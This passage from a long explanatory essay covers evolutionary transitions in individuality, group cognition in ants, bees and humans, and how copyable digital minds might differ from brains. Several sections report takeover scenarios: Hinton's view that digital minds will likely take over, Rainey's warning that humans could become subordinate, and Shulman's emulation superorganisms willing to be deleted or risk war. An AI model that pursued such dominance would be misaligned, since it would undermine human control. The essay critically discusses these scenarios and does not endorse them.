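Cancer is the equivalent failure in a body. A body begins as a clone, but cells mutate as they divide, and a large body needs many divisions. A mutant cell that ignores the signals to stop dividing can grow into a tumour. The tumour usually dies with its host, but Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, points to a few cancers that pass between dogs, between Tasmanian devils and between shellfish. These tumours started as parts of an animal and are now separate lineages, with selection acting on them over many generations.

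Mitochondria pose the same danger, but the safeguard is different. In most species, offspring inherit them from only one parent. If both parents contributed mitochondria, the two sets could compete inside the same cells, and the set that copied itself faster could spread even if it made the cell work worse.

### Kin selection or group selection?

Biologists disagree about how to describe the evolution of insect colonies. Hamilton's inclusive fitness approach weights the effects of a worker's behaviour on her relatives by how closely they are related to her. Group-selection accounts start from competition between colonies. The entomologist E. O. Wilson, who had done much to popularise Hamilton's idea, later argued that close relatedness was more a consequence of colony life than its cause.

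Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's proof of equivalence implies that part of the dispute is about which description to use. In a simple case, high relatedness within colonies and large differences between colonies describe the same population. How colonies originated is easier to test. Bourke reports that colonies with distinct worker bodies originated where a single monogamous female founded the nest, which suggests that high relatedness came first. Ecology can also matter. According to Gizmodo's *Could Humans Evolve into a Giant Hive Mind?*, Wilson and Bert Hölldobler's *The Superorganism* connected the move to colony life with storing food from several sources. In Hamilton's rule, the advantage of storing food is part of the benefit, *b*.

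### Why so few transitions?

Most organisms are still single cells and most insects still breed for themselves, which is odd if collectives do so well. Some transitions are rarer than others. Multicellular life has evolved at least 20 times, most recently about 200 million years ago, according to Physics Today's *Lab yeast makes evolutionary leap to multicellularity* (2011). Complex cells, as far as anyone knows, evolved only once.

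The early stages are probably the hardest. The benefits of helping vary with food and weather, so a period that favours helping may end before workers evolve sterility. In a small colony, the queen is also more likely to die before her workers, and each worker has few rivals for her place, so workers have good reason to keep the ability to mate. Bourke suggests that a colony which gets past this stage can become more stable as it grows. A larger colony produces more, and each worker has less chance of becoming queen, so she gains less by keeping the ability to mate. Many lineages may have started along this path and failed, but we cannot count those that died out because of internal conflict.

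Some colonial species have also evolved back towards solitary life when conditions changed, as Gizmodo notes. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* points out that simple and complex levels of organisation continue to coexist after a transition. Bacteria, for example, survived the evolution of complex cells and now live on and inside the bodies that those cells formed. We can infer from the history of transitions that collectives sometimes become very successful, but not that they replace individuals.

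### Could people become a colony?

Human groups have division of labour, stored food and ways of punishing cheats, but they lack most of the other conditions for becoming a single individual. Most members are not close relatives, nearly all can have children, and people constantly move between groups. The biologist Joan Strassmann told Gizmodo that humans have "far too much conflict" to form an organism. Others think a transition is already under way or happened long ago. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal by Andersson and Czárán that human bands joined by a distinctive culture became a higher-level unit more than half a million years ago.

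Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers a human hive extremely improbable, mainly because human societies, unlike beehives, don't produce offspring societies that resemble them. One society may expand and displace another, but Rainey compares this to grey squirrels displacing red ones in Britain. A government could in principle force people into closed groups, forbid marriage between groups, and split each group that met some target in two. Selection would then act on groups. But individuals would gain by breaking the rules, so somebody outside the groups would have to enforce them forever.

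Rainey argues more broadly that outside conditions can start a transition, which he calls ecological scaffolding. For example, mats of microbes might grow around separate reeds in a pond. When one mat sinks and dies, cells drift over from another and found a new mat on the empty reed. The mats cannot reproduce on their own, but the spacing of the reeds gives them something close to parents and offspring. Over time, selection among mats can favour cells that build longer-lasting mats and spread more reliably, until the mats can reproduce without the reeds.

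An experiment in the same article tests the beginning of this process. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell put equal numbers of red and green bacteria into each of 60 small wells. The strains differed only in the fluorescent protein that gave them their colour, and the green one grew faster. Every 48 hours, the experimenters discarded half of the communities and founded new ones with two samples of about 100 cells from each of the rest. When they chose the survivors at random, green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities with the most even mixture, the mixtures lasted, which shows that an outside selector can hold a partnership together against selection within it. Mathematical models predict that the partners would then evolve to stay together unaided, but the experiment did not run long enough to show this.

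### A parent, a child and an AI

Rainey thinks people could form an egalitarian partnership with AI much more easily than they could form a hive. People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. AI devices don't reproduce, but anyone can copy their contents. Suppose a law required everyone to carry a personal AI, and parents to copy what their AI had learned onto a new device for each child. Children would then inherit from both the human and the AI. If some human–AI pairs had more children than others because of how the two worked together, selection would act on the pairs. In 2023 Rainey called such transitions "imminently realizable", and worried that states or religious groups might use them to control people.

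Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg described a looser arrangement in 2025. In the opening of their article, which Bownds (2025) reprinted in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, they imagine an AI system spread through society that advises people, learns from them and persists without copying itself. They see early signs of this in AI's influence on jobs, education and the choice of partners, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). Humans might eventually supply reproduction and energy while AI serves as the hub for information, much as mitochondria and the nucleus divide the work of a cell.

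In a 2026 article, Rainey distinguishes three routes, which differ in whether the composite of human and AI has descendants.

| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | Does the composite reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI infrastructure | No, developers update it | No |
| AI lineages that copy themselves and pair with people | Yes | It could, if the pairs became reliably coupled |
| AI passed from parents to children | Only when families copy it | Yes, if the copying is reliable |

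Lasting infrastructure is the route closest to today's AI and to the system Rainey and Hochberg imagined. It can change which people have more children, as farming did, but it doesn't produce a lineage of human–AI units. Rainey allows a borderline case in which institutions let people reproduce only together with a particular AI. He considers inheritance from parents the clearest candidate for what he calls an autogenic transition, in which a lineage makes its own new component and later inherits it.

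The article also describes how this could happen to firms, which compete but seldom reproduce. If a firm's routines, training methods and decisions were all encoded in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place and hire new staff to work with it. The new firm might resemble its parent closely enough for selection to act on such firms. However, the new firm's software would descend from the parent firm's software, while its employees would come from the labour market and not descend from the parent's employees. The lineage may therefore belong to the AI system, with people as part of its environment.

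### Is dependence enough?

People depend on many things that are not parts of them. Most people need clothing to survive a northern winter, and large cities need farming to feed themselves. Rainey himself treats tools and language as influences on human evolution that remain outside the individual. In reply to a similar objection about hammers, he says AI is different because it learns from its user and responds immediately, so the two can quickly become dependent on each other. That may be true, but learning within a lifetime isn't selection among pairs. Selection among pairs can go no faster than people have children, and ten human generations take about 250 years.

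Dependence also has to be mutual and inherited. Aphids carry *Buchnera*, bacteria that live in their cells and pass from mother to offspring. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* gives the pair as an example of unrelated partners that came together. *Buchnera* can reach the next generation only if the aphid breeds, so what harms the aphid generally harms the bacteria. A commercial AI model, by contrast, can spread without its users having children, because its developer can sell it to millions of people at once. Even a model that made its users less likely to have children could still spread.

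Rainey's proposal for inherited AI faces much the same objection he raises against human hives, because it relies on a law that people would have reasons to evade. A child who can buy a better AI than a parent's old one will often do so, and the line of inheritance then ends. The law would become unnecessary only if the inherited AI were so well adapted to the family that replacing it did more harm than good. This could happen, but nobody has shown that it would.

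Researchers could look for a real transition much as geneticists look for heredity, by checking whether children's AI systems resembled their parents' more than those of neighbours with similar incomes and tastes. They would also need evidence that some combinations of person and AI left more descendants because of how the two worked together, and that the descendants inherited the combination. Separating the partners would be the most telling test. An aphid without its bacteria barely reproduces, and a mitochondrion outside a cell doesn't reproduce at all. Today, people without AI have children as readily as anyone else, and developers copy AI models without regard to family lines. By that standard no transition has begun, and the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) notes that Rainey's article doesn't predict one.

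If a transition did occur, people might not control the result. In the ancient merger of an archaeon and a bacterium, the archaeon's side became the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but subordinate, and that having built the AI would not protect them. Hochberg is calmer, and told the Max Planck Institute that many transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of life. Both can be right, since a transition can produce a stable whole and still leave its parts worse off.

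A new evolutionary individual would not necessarily be a new mind. A cluster of snowflake yeast, for example, reproduces as a unit but does not think. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a human–AI composite could have some of the properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation to become a cognitive individual.

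## Do animal and human groups think better than their members?

A group such as a jury or research team can solve problems without being a single individual in the evolutionary sense. Testing whether a group thinks better than its members requires giving both the same problem. This is rarely possible, because groups and individuals usually face different problems. An exception is moving an awkward load through a narrow space, which ants and people can do both alone and together.

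### Ants and people in the same maze

Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, gave ants and human volunteers a T-shaped load to move through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The load gets through only by an indirect series of turns, and the obvious move, pushing the long end of the T through the first slit, fails. The team built the maze in different sizes with the same proportions. The ants worked alone, in groups of about seven, or in groups of about 80, and the people worked alone, in groups of six to nine, or in a group of 26, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024). The ants pulled the load because it smelled of food after a night in a bag of cat food, as Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* (2025) reports.

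Ants on this task communicate mainly by feeling how the load moves. To match this, the experimenters told some of the human groups not to speak or gesture, and had them wear surgical masks and sunglasses. Other groups could talk freely. The blogger Giancotti read the percentages for people below off the paper's charts, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*.

| Who moved the load | Result |
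|---|---|
| One ant | Very few ever solved it |
| About 7 ants | About half solved it eventually |
| About 80 ants | All solved it eventually |
| One person | About 60% solved it in under 13 attempts |
| A silent group of people | About 17% solved it in under 13 attempts |
| A talking group of people | About 75% solved it in under 13 attempts |

On average people still did better than ants, though the best ants beat the worst people. Ants did much better in groups than alone, while people working in silence did worse.

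No ant understands the maze, however many are pulling. The team explained the result with a computer model in which an ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then mostly pulls whichever way the load is already moving. With 80 ants, no single newcomer can change the load's direction, so the load keeps going until it hits a wall, then slides along the wall until it reaches an opening. The load's steady course works as a short-term memory that no ant has. A small group lacks this steadiness, and its load wanders back into dead ends.

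Silent people also went along with the load's movement once it had started. In effect, the first few to pull chose the direction by majority vote, and the rest followed. But each person had their own plan, and many seem to have dropped it for the move they expected others to choose. That was usually the obvious move, which fails in this maze.

Mind Matters' *Sometimes the hive mind wins against the human mind* objects that people solve problems by exchanging abstract ideas, which the experimenters had forbidden. This is a fair complaint about the silent groups, but the article overlooks the groups that could talk. Those groups needed slightly fewer attempts than individuals but took longer, because they spent tens of seconds discussing what to do before moving. Talking removed the disadvantage that silent groups had, but it gave little further benefit. Overall, the talking groups performed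 about as well as their average member and worse than their best one, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*.

"Better than its members" can mean better than the average member, better than the best member, or better than the same number of members working separately. The last is often the fairest test. *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* applied it to small monkeys, comparing real groups with "virtual" ones made by pooling the scores of animals tested alone. The real groups solved more problems and solved them faster, mostly because the animals kept trying for longer, especially after a companion had succeeded.

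The maze is also only one kind of problem. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects older experiments, and groups did better in most of them. In a 1936 study, for example, groups learned mazes faster and with fewer false moves than individuals. Ants don't always benefit from greater numbers. *The interplay between maze complexity, colony size, learning and memory in ants* (Saar, Gilad and colleagues, 2017) tested a desert ant whose workers search for food alone, and in complex mazes the larger colonies took longer to find it.

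### Why pooling helps, and when it stops

A group can judge better than its members even if none of them has a good idea that the others lack. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the first jury theorem, which concerns a majority vote between two options, one of them correct. If the voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

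If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and exactly two are right about 43% of the time. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time, more often than any one of them. With eleven voters the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%. An expert who is right 80% of the time would be more reliable than the group of eleven but less reliable than a group of 21. *Swarm Intelligence in Animal Groups* finds that, for animals, the choice between following an expert and following the group depends on the group's size and how varied its members' information is.

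The weak point is the assumption that voters err independently. A secret ballot stops them from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that their errors can still coincide, because the voters have heard the same witnesses and grown up with the same ideas. In the extreme case, if all eleven jurors believe one witness who is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time. AI models trained on much the same data can also share errors.

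Partly shared information has a stranger effect. Suppose each voter relies half the time on their own observation and half the time on a cue that everyone shares, and both are right 60% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time, but the majority's accuracy can differ.

| Number of voters | Majority right, all independent | Majority right, half relying on a shared cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
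| 5 | 68% | 63% |
| 11 | 75% | 62% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% |

In the right-hand column, the best group is small. When the cue is wrong, each voter has only a 30% chance of being right, so a small group will sometimes be right by luck, but a large one almost never will. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* notes that animals' opinions are often correlated in this way, and that small groups have often been the most accurate.

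Other kinds of dependence can make a group more accurate. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes work by the political scientist Krishna Ladha showing that a majority vote is more accurate when some members tend to be right where others are wrong. *The wisdom of stalemates* found that, in a model with a shared cue, animals that exchanged opinions until they agreed were more accurate than those that followed the simple majority of their first opinions.

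When a group works on a puzzle, one person may find the answer and the rest have to accept it, so being able to recognise a good answer matters more than independence. *The more the merrier* gave people two hard problems that about 18% of them could solve. Of those who failed, 88% accepted a correct solution to the first problem, but only 36% accepted one to the second. A group of eleven would contain at least one solver nearly nine times out of ten. If the solvers and everyone they convinced voted for the right answer, it would get about 90% of the votes on the first problem but 48% on the second, so a very large group would almost certainly vote down the right answer to the second. The talking groups in the maze had a similar difficulty, because they could not reliably tell from discussion whose lead to follow.

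### How honeybees choose a home

Honeybees can choose a nest site together without any one bee needing to know which site is best. When a colony splits, thousands of bees leave with a queen and gather in a cluster while scouts look for a new nest site. Most bees never visit a site, and most of those that do visit only one. Yet swarms consistently agree on the best site, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*.

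A scout that has found a site returns and performs a waggle dance that shows other bees where it is. The better she judges the site, the more intensely she dances. Other scouts fly out, inspect the site themselves and dance for it if they approve. Every scout stops dancing after a while, however good her site, so a site that attracts few recruits loses support. *The neglected bee trees* describes this gradual forgetting. Scouts also give "stop-signals" to bees that are dancing for a rival site, and a bee that receives several withdraws her support. The swarm decides when enough scouts support the same site. The whole process takes hours or days.

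*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* puts these steps into one equation for the share of bees, *x*ᵢ, that support site *i*:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = γᵢ*x*ᵤ + ρᵢ*x*ᵤ*x*ᵢ − αᵢ*x*ᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼᵢ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵤ is the share of bees not yet committed to any site. Support for a site rises as uncommitted bees discover it (at rate γ) and as its supporters recruit them (ρ). It falls as supporters lose interest (α) and as supporters of rival sites silence them (β). Recruitment magnifies small differences. Suppose two sites start with ten scouts each. Before she stops dancing, each scout for the better site recruits two replacements, while each scout for the worse site recruits one. After three rounds the better site has 80 supporters and the worse still has ten.

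No bee has compared the two sites. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* finds the same pattern when bees choose where to feed, and *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* describes a similar contest in house-hunting ants, whose scouts wait longer before recruiting others to a poor nest. The bees' procedure also protects some of the independence that the jury theorem requires, because a scout who visits a site after watching a dance still judges it for herself. The bees also all need the same thing, a good nest, whereas the members of most human committees have differing needs.

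### Are some groups smarter in general?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a single "general factor" of intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups by giving teams of two to five people tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, negotiation and a game of checkers against a computer. Teams that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. According to AI Impacts' summary, a team's general ability had more to do with how well its members coordinated than with their average or highest intelligence. It was higher in teams whose members were good at reading emotions from faces and took turns in conversation more evenly.

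Other psychologists questioned the statistics. In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined the published data and argued that a single factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also argued that correlations between tasks could come from a few teams that made little effort, because such teams do badly at everything and can make unrelated skills look connected. In the same year Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported their own experiments, in which members' individual IQs explained most of the differences between groups.

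The largest reply is a 2021 analysis by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others, which combined 22 studies with 1,356 groups. It supported a general factor and found that the way groups worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did. Woolley and her colleagues collected much of the data, so independent replication would be more useful than another pooled analysis. The factor also compares groups only with other groups, so even if it is real, it does not show whether a team does better than its best member would have alone.

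### The collective brain

All these experiments last minutes or hours. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that the important human group is much larger and has been accumulating knowledge for thousands of generations. People survive in the Arctic with fitted clothing, snow houses and harpoons that no one person could invent in a lifetime. They learn to make these from others, mostly whoever seems most successful, and occasionally improve them. Henrich calls the result a collective brain. He points to European explorers who starved or fell ill in places where local people lived well, although the explorers' brains were no worse.

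Henrich's mathematical model, published in 2004, starts from the Price equation. Each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person alive. Most fall short, but a few, by luck or insight, do better than their model. The average skill then changes by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much copies vary. With more learners, it is more likely that at least one of them will surpass the model. If α is 8 and β is 1, a population of 1,000 loses about half a unit of skill per generation, while a population of 5,000 gains about 1.1. Skills that are harder to copy have a larger α, so a shrinking population would lose its most difficult skills first.

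Henrich's main example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Only a few thousand people lived there when Europeans arrived. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but their descendants gave up both. Henrich argues that this happened because the island had too few learners to keep up the more difficult skills.

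Critics dispute both the Tasmanian example and the model. Tasmanians may have given up fishing because other food yielded more for the same effort, and stopped making some tools because they no longer needed them. The anthropologist Dwight Read found that hunter-gatherers' toolkits vary more with their environment than with population size. In 2016 the philosopher Krist Vaesen and colleagues questioned the model's assumption that everyone can identify and copy the single best person, and concluded that the evidence did not show that population size drives cultural complexity.

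A weaker version of Henrich's claim has better support. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that larger Pacific island populations had more kinds of fishing tools, although they could compare only ten societies. In a laboratory game run by Maxime Derex and colleagues, larger groups were better at preserving the design of a complicated fishing net. Larger groups seem to be better at keeping the knowledge they have, at least where their members can learn from one another. It is still unclear how much of Tasmania's history this explains.

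### Selection among societies

If knowledge and customs differ between societies, selection can act on those differences. Boyd, Peter Richerson and others call this cultural group selection. A society whose customs help its members cooperate may conquer its neighbours, outgrow them, attract migrants or be copied by others.

Culture can keep the between-group term of the Price equation large. When people marry into a neighbouring village, they bring their genes, which makes the two villages more alike genetically. But their children usually grow up speaking the local language and following local rules, so the villages can stay culturally distinct. Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated in 2009 that cultural differences between neighbouring societies were at least ten times as large as genetic ones, measured on the same scale.

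Customs spread slowly when their spread depends on groups dying out. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how often groups broke up, and concluded that a custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Imitation can be much faster, but it is less like selection among groups, because a village can adopt its neighbour's irrigation rules while both villages and all their inhabitants survive.

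Steven Pinker and other critics object, as Rainey does, that societies rarely have offspring. They also argue that people design many institutions, so the idea of "selection" adds little to an ordinary historical account. These objections are weaker against the narrower claim that customs spread when the groups that practise them prosper.

### Did human brains shrink?

If a society stores knowledge for its members, each of them might manage with a smaller brain that uses less energy. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva, James Traniello and colleagues analysed 985 skulls and dated a fall in human brain size to about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that brains shrank because people had begun to rely on group decisions and shared knowledge, and they pointed to ants, in which social life can go with smaller brains.

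Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data the next year and found no such fall. More than half of the skulls came from roughly the last century, and only a few came from the period when the change was supposed to have occurred. DeSilva's team replied in 2023 that brains had become smaller, but that when and why were open questions. Even a confirmed decrease would be weak evidence for the explanation, since smaller bodies or poorer diets could also produce smaller brains. The comparison with ants is also loose, because human farmers and townspeople still had to think for themselves about much besides their work.

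### Why clever members are harder to organise

Human success depends on shared culture. Nobody could build a modern city from scratch, and few people could even feed themselves alone in an unfamiliar forest. But shared culture depends on individuals with brains able to learn it, and the number of those individuals has grown. Societies, firms and research teams have made that growth possible without turning their members into sterile workers or merging their minds.

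Cleverness also makes it harder for a group to agree. Ofer Feinerman, who led the maze research, told Nautilus that everyone who enters the puzzle understands it and has a different idea of how to solve it, so people struggle to agree and often settle for bad solutions. Ants avoid this problem because they have only one idea, to carry the load home. In a group of 26 people, any of the 325 pairs may disagree. Talking can settle a disagreement, but it takes time, and confident members may prevail over those who are right.

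Differences of interest are a separate problem. Feinerman, quoted by the Weizmann Institute, said that the ants in a nest are all sisters with common interests. People who agree about how to move a piano may still disagree about who should own it. Better communication helps a group settle disagreements about method, but it needs pay, rules or trust to deal with conflicting interests.

Groups of people still did better than groups of ants on average, even when the people were silent, so these results don't show that clever members are a handicap in general. Giancotti points out that the experiment also gave people no paper, computers, training or day to think the problem over, and human groups usually rely on such things when a problem is too large for one person.

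## What changes when minds can be copied?

When one person learns a skill, everyone else still has to learn it from the beginning. A surgeon can write textbooks and train assistants for years, but she can't give them the connections between neurons that make her good at surgery, and those connections are lost when she dies. AI programs don't have this limit, because what they learn can be copied. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, came to believe this gives them a decisive advantage over us.

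### Mortal computation

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers, adjusted during training, that set how strongly its parts influence one another. Any digital computer that runs the same program with the same weights will behave in the same way. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls such a model immortal because somebody can load the stored weights onto another computer if the first one burns down.

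Hinton contrasts this with "mortal" computation, where knowledge works only on the hardware that learned it. Brains work this way, because one person's connection strengths suit that person's neurons and would be useless in another brain. Engineers could also build mortal computers from analog circuits, using a learning procedure that exploits each circuit's quirks. These computers would use very little power, but their knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed unless a newer machine had learned to imitate their outputs. Hinton compares this imitation to education, "a slow and painful process".

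Identical copies can also pool what they learn. Suppose four copies of a model each read different documents, and one of the weights they share is 0.50. Their reading would change it to 0.54, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.53. They all adopt the average, 0.52, and do the same for every other weight. The four are then identical again, and each has gained something from documents it never read. This works because a given weight has the same function in every copy. Two networks that learned separately may do similar work with quite different weights, and averaging those would usually produce nonsense.

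Hinton concluded that digital minds would probably take over and that humanity was likely "just a passing stage", according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. Efficient learning alone doesn't establish that. As with bigger brains, it also matters what resources the ability requires and whether it leads to more copies.

### How much faster than talking?

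Speech carries about 39 bits per second in each of 17 languages, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Faster languages carry fewer bits per syllable. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) estimates that ordinary English conversation carries only 13 bits per second, because a listener who follows the context can predict much of what comes next.

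In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits when they average their weights. A person speaking nonstop at 39 bits per second would need about 800 years to convey that much, or about 2,400 years at 13 bits per second.

These figures exaggerate the advantage, because many of the changes in the trillion-bit message are tiny or redundant, so it contains less than a trillion bits of knowledge. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that an average adult has learned 12.5 million bits about how English works, most of it the meanings of words. At 39 bits per second, that would take only 89 hours to say. Children need years because nobody can recite this knowledge to them, so they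 have to work it out from examples. Copies that share weights skip most of that work, which probably matters more than the speed of the connection.

### Speed, copying, editing, backup and expansion

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three ways a mind could far surpass ours, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* summarise. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds into a system that far outperforms any existing one across many general fields. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, however long they take, much as people can do work that other animals can't. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, according to AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent*, but Bostrom reserves the term for something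 much more powerful.

Bostrom estimates that electronic components can be ten million times faster than neurons. A program wouldn't think ten million times faster as a result, since it may need many more steps to do the same work, but even a much smaller speedup would matter. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes an example from Bostrom's book in which a software copy of a brain, running 10,000 times faster than the original, could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The copy would still have to wait for the outside world. A biologist running at that speed would experience each day spent waiting for bacteria to grow as about 27 years.

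Training a model is expensive, but an extra copy needs only a chip to run on. Copying leads most directly to collective superintelligence, so it helps most with work that can be divided into parts. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online, where someone who thinks and types ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only slightly sooner. Adding researchers may not bring proportionally more discoveries either. In the discussion below the notes, one commenter claims that significant advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, and blames poor organisation. Others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Both problems could also limit a thousand copies of a brilliant scientist.

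An engineer can edit a copy of a digital mind, test it and discard it if it is worse, which a surgeon can't do with a patient's brain. Repeated editing could lead to quality superintelligence, but only if somebody can find changes that help. Nobody yet understands what most of the weights in a large model do, so developers still make most improvements by further training.

A digital mind's stored weights can outlast any particular machine, so an accident that would end a human life would erase only what the mind has learned since its last backup. This can raise the mind's fitness without making it cleverer, but somebody still has to keep the file and have a reason to run it again.

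**Expansion.** A human brain has to fit inside a skull and, at birth, through a pelvis, while a digital network can spread over as many chips as its owner can afford. But a larger network doesn't always know more. In an interview excerpted in Digital Scholarship, Hinton said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and a human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots knew far more. He took this as a sign that they had a better way of learning. But chatbots also read vastly more text than anyone could in a lifetime, and much of a brain is used for seeing, moving and running a body, so we can't tell from this comparison which would learn more from the same experience.

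Bostrom thinks any of his three forms could eventually produce the others. For example, a large enough group of digital researchers might design a better kind of mind than their own.

### Copies willing to be deleted

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology that would scan a human brain and run it as software that behaves as the person would. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that competition would favour groups of emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the idea to other intelligent programs.

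One of Shulman's mechanisms relies on people working much better at some times than at others, and not at all while asleep. Suppose an ordinary emulation rests as its human original did, and works 10 hours a day at an average of 60% of its best. It then produces the equivalent of 6 hours of its best work a day. A superorganism instead saves a copy of the emulation at its sharpest. For each one-hour job, it runs a duplicate of the saved copy, keeps the finished work and deletes the duplicate, then starts another on the same chip. If each duplicate stays at its best for the hour, the chip produces 24 hours of best work a day, four times as much.

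Now let both kinds of emulation compete for work, and suppose that a chip rents for $6 a day.

| Price of one hour's best work | Ordinary emulation earns per day | Superorganism earns per chip per day |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $12.00 | $48.00 |
| $1.00 | $6.00 | $24.00 |
| $0.50 | $3.00 | $12.00 |
| $0.25 | $1.50 | $6.00 |

At $2 an hour, ordinary emulations and superorganisms both make a profit, so both make more copies, and the extra workers push the wage down. At $1, an ordinary emulation can only just pay its rent, but the superorganism still makes $18 a day on every chip, so it keeps copying. At 50 cents, ordinary emulations that live on their wages can no longer afford to run. Copying stops when the wage reaches 25 cents, and by then superorganisms do all the work.

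An advantage much smaller than fourfold would be enough. If the superorganism were only 10% more productive, the price would settle at about 91 cents, and an ordinary emulation would earn $5.45 a day, less than its $6 rent. All three of Lewontin's conditions hold here, because emulations differ in their willingness to be deleted, copies inherit that willingness, and the willing lineages get more chips.

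Shulman thinks the larger gains would come from training. A superorganism could put a million copies through different courses, keep the best performers as templates for the next generation and delete the rest. Animal breeders select in a similar way, but here a generation could be as short as a course. The gains would also compound, so if each round added 5%, output would double after 15 rounds.

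To explain why someone might agree to be deleted, Shulman cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that psychological continuity matters more than strict personal identity. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. Only a few willing people would be needed, because each could be copied any number of times.

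Shulman gives the example of a war between two powers that could each destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but for a superorganism that could rebuild its hardware quickly, it would be much like the deletions it carries out every day. Hinton suggests that digital minds should be less prone to war than we are because they did not evolve. If Shulman is right, competition among digital minds could remove that protection.

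### Clans of copies

Shulman draws on the economist Robin Hanson's work on the economics of emulations, but Hanson was unconvinced. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, he notes that evolution and human organisations have achieved strong loyalty mostly on small scales. People in a team share values more than people in a nation do. Keeping values the same across a huge system could take a lot of effort, because its parts adapt to different local conditions.

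He also doubts that copies need to share values to get most of the gains. Before making copies, an emulation could agree to the terms of their lives, including when they will end. In the example above, an ordinary emulation could sell one-hour copies of itself at its sharpest under such a contract, making its chip as productive as the superorganism's. Hanson admits that there would be some selection for emulations that accept these deals peacefully, but accepting a short life under a contract requires much less than devotion to a superorganism.

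Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world in which human brains can be copied and run as software, called emulations. Most emulations are copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people, perhaps a thousand or fewer. The copies of each person form a clan, whose members trust each other more than outsiders and protect the clan's reputation. Clans compete for work, and wages are close to what it costs to run an emulation. Many copies are made for a single job, then end or retire to run at a slower, cheaper speed. Hanson expects emulations to still have friends, love affairs and office politics, because he thinks people will learn to copy brains long before they understand them well enough to redesign them.

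The argument depends most on that last assumption. Shulman expects most changes to an emulation to leave it impaired or mentally ill, but thinks a few might make it more productive. In a market with almost no profit, every competitor would be under pressure to adopt those changes, even at some risk to its sanity or values. Hanson's clans would stay more human if there were fewer useful changes to find. His winners would be digital but recognisably human, and most would descend from a tiny fraction of the people alive today.

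### Minds that merge

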